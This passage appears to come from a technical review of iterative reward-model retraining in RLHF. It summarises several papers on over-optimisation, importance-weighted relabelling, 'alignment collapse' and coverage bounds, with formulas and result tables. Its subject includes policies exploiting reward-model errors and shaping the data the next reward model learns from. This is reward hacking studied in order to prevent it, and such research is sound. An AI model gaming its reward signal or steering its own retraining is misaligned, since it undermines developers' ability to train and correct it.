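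When Wolf and colleagues started a round from a later policy, they also measured the KL penalty from that policy, so the starting point and the anchor changed together. But they set λ to 0.0001, which made the penalty only 0.02 points of reward for a policy 200 nats from its anchor. The anchor therefore had almost no effect, and the differences in results must come from the starting point. Runs that continued from the last policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to long training, which had left these policies with too little variety. Starting from blended weights gave steady improvement but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly.

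They also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two became more alike as the policy approached the responses in the reward model's training data, then diverged as it moved past them. Retraining therefore moves the region where the reward model is reliable, but the policy can still leave that region before the next round.

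Repeated rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy trained against it gives the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard proof of convergence to a stable model doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can change the trained policy a lot. A strong KL penalty toward a fixed anchor would limit the change in the policy. The formula for the best policy implies that if no score changes by more than ε between rounds, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ε/λ). For ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.2 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.1. The penalty in these experiments is so weak that it effectively doesn't limit how much the policy can change.

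### Reweighting the labels a developer already has

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model without buying any labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama start with comparisons of responses from the initial model. After a stretch of policy training, they fit a new reward model to the same comparisons, multiplying the loss on each one by an importance weight:

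w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_0(y_w|x) · π_0(y_l|x) ].

The numerator of the weight is the chance that the current policy would write this pair of responses, and the denominator is the chance that the initial model would. The annotator's preference doesn't depend on which model wrote the pair, so its probability cancels out of the ratio. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's own responses.

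Reweighting helps when the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere. Suppose answers improve up to 100 words and then get worse, but the reward model can learn only a straight-line effect of length. If it is trained mostly on 50-word answers, it learns that longer is better. If the policy now writes 150-word answers, the weights emphasise the few long answers in the data, and the new reward model learns that shorter is better. With enough data, a reward model that could represent the true reward would not need the weights.

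However, a few comparisons can end up with nearly all the weight. By a standard approximation, N weighted comparisons are equivalent to about N/C(π)² unweighted ones, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the argument for anchoring to the reward data. The coefficient is squared because each comparison contains two responses. In the earlier three-response example, where response C made up only 1% of the reward data, 1,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 300 unweighted ones for the policy that writes C 10% of the time and about 4 for the policy that writes it 40% of the time. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama prove a related bound, in which the error from limited data grows in proportion to the largest weight. For typical reward models, if that weight doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

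The problem is severe for language models because the ratios multiply over tokens. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more probable, the response becomes 17,000 times more probable, and a comparison of two such responses gets a weight of about 300 million. The experiments with language models therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which would turn 300 million into 1.02. They also cap the ratio at 10 beforehand, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. A comparison that the current policy is e^100 times less likely to produce than the initial model still gets a weight of about 0.90.

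The gains are surprisingly large for such mild weights. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model ranked above a reference response.

| Task and policy | Initial model | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
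| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Only the first row is an average over several seeds. In a further test, retraining the reward model twice raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%, with GPT-4.1 Nano both labelling the data and judging the results.

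Each time Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model, they also move the KL penalty's anchor to the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. In a single-seed test with Pythia 1B, moving the anchor alone accounted for about 8 of the 12 points gained over ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

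The other 4 points may not come from the weights either. Powers of up to 0.03 make the weights much less uniform, yet they did no better than 0.001. A second reward model may make different errors from the first, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the published ablations don't include such a run. The best evidence for the weights is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model. There the method used the full weights and came close to the best policy in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

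The method also requires the probability of every labelled response under the model that wrote it. This rules out public datasets from unknown models, unless a developer first fits a model to the data, as Dai and colleagues did for BSPO. Developers can also avoid buying labels by labelling fresh outputs automatically. *Reward Learning on Policy*, a 2024 method, groups the policy's responses by meaning and treats one from the largest group as preferred, although the most common answer is not necessarily the best. In a reimplementation by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, it averaged 57.1% on summaries with Pythia 1B, below ordinary PPO.

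### How the policy's outputs shape the next reward model

When annotators label the policy's own outputs, the policy determines what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and takes the other's response into account. The policy moves first by writing responses, and the reward model follows by retraining on them. A policy that allowed for the retraining would maximise, apart from its KL penalty,

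r(x, y) + ⟨ g, I(x, y) ⟩.

I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters when response y gets slightly more weight in the reward model's training data, and g is the direction in which changing those parameters raises the policy's average score. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two point the same way. Ordinary training maximises only r(x, y). Changing the KL penalty's anchor from a fixed model to the previous policy doesn't remove the extra term or alter its form, because the penalty doesn't contain the reward model's parameters.

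Retraining can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse," in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining on the resulting outputs strengthens that error. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Such a model may correct an error in one region by creating another elsewhere, so accurate labels on bad outputs may not be enough to prevent collapse. In their main simulation, the reward model also trained on only the latest 50 outputs, and the policy improved at first before drifting away from the best solution. Pooling, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, keeps older data in the training set.

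Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. If the reward model learns by least squares, the approximation is

−( r(x, y) − true reward ) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²,

where ∇r(x, y) measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers overrated responses and raises underrated ones. In the four-response example, the reward model overrates D by 6 points. If the squared gradient is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.5, D's adjusted score is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, which is below C's 3.

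This version requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. A practical version uses the difference between the scores from the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the correction lowers it further, on the assumption that the score is still too high.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a chat model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds. A second language model supplied the preferences, and a third compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary retraining on 440 questions and lost on 256, with the rest tied. The practical version won on 242 and lost on 201, with 374 ties. This small lead is significant at the 0.05 level in their one-sided test (p = 0.029) but would not be in a two-sided test (p = 0.057). They also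 retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limits its capacity and may make collapse more likely than in a full-scale system.

### Why better policies can supply better data

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a more optimistic result in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* With a KL penalty toward a fixed π_0, a policy's outputs cover the best policy better as its own performance improves. This matters because a developer wants labels on the kinds of responses the best policy would write, but doesn't know that policy in advance.

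Let J(π) be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, J* its highest possible value, and π* the policy that achieves it. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of π* when π writes the data. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, then

C* ≤ 1 + κ · ( J* − J(π) ) / λ, where κ = (u − 1)² / (u − 1 − log u) and u = e^(2R/λ).

The result applies to policies that stay within a factor of e^(R/λ) of π_0's probabilities, as π* always does. The result fails without the penalty, because one policy might always write the best response and another a slightly worse one. Their rewards would be almost equal, but they would never write the same response.

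The guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong. With R = 1 and a policy 0.1 short of the optimum, C* is at most 1.9 at λ = 1 and 12.6 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1 the bound is about 485 million, which is no better than the limit the penalty already implies. A fixed anchor can therefore make each round's labels more useful for later rounds, but only by restricting how far the policy moves.

Huang, Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep old comparisons. They pool the data from a series of steadily improving policies and fit a final policy with the pessimistic method of Liu and colleagues. After an initial period, the final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, regardless of the number of possible responses. The constants still grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

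The algorithm reduces the number of labels needed by using existing reward models that are only roughly right, such as a score for word overlap with an expert's summary. Each reward model defines a policy, and the algorithm chooses which policy writes the next responses for people to label. It favours the policy that wins most often against the current one, and returns to the current policy when none of the others does better. The imperfect reward models influence which responses people see, but people still decide which are better. It is sound to stop collecting data from a policy because it rarely wins, but choosing one that wins often doesn't guarantee good coverage.

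### The price of moving further

The coverage coefficient can be used to estimate roughly how many old labels it takes to match one new label. The coefficient is at least e^KL, so when the policy is at a KL divergence of d nats from the source of the data, it takes at least e^(2d) fully weighted old comparisons to match one fresh comparison.

| Distance from the old data | Old comparisons worth 1,000 fresh ones |
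|---|---|
| 1 nat | at least 7,400 |
| 3 nats | at least 400,000 |
| 6 nats (about best of 1,000) | at least 160 million |

These figures apply when the reward model learns the new region entirely from the weighted data. Real reward models generalise from one region to another, so old labels are often more useful than the figures imply. But the table shows why Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, with about 278,000 comparisons, had to flatten the weights almost completely.

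Reweighting needs no new labels, and in a test with Pythia 1B, retraining the reward model twice increased the total running time by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes. Fresh labels let the policy move much further, with positive gold scores beyond 200 nats, but those experiments used labels from a gold model, which required only computation. None of these papers compares reweighting with fresh human labels at the same total cost.

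Gauthier and colleagues analyse a design in which each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from a fixed reference model, as do Huang, Li and colleagues. If that reference is the initial model, π_0, half of the labelled responses come from it, so the labels a developer buys keep training the reward model on the initial model's region while also training it on the new one.
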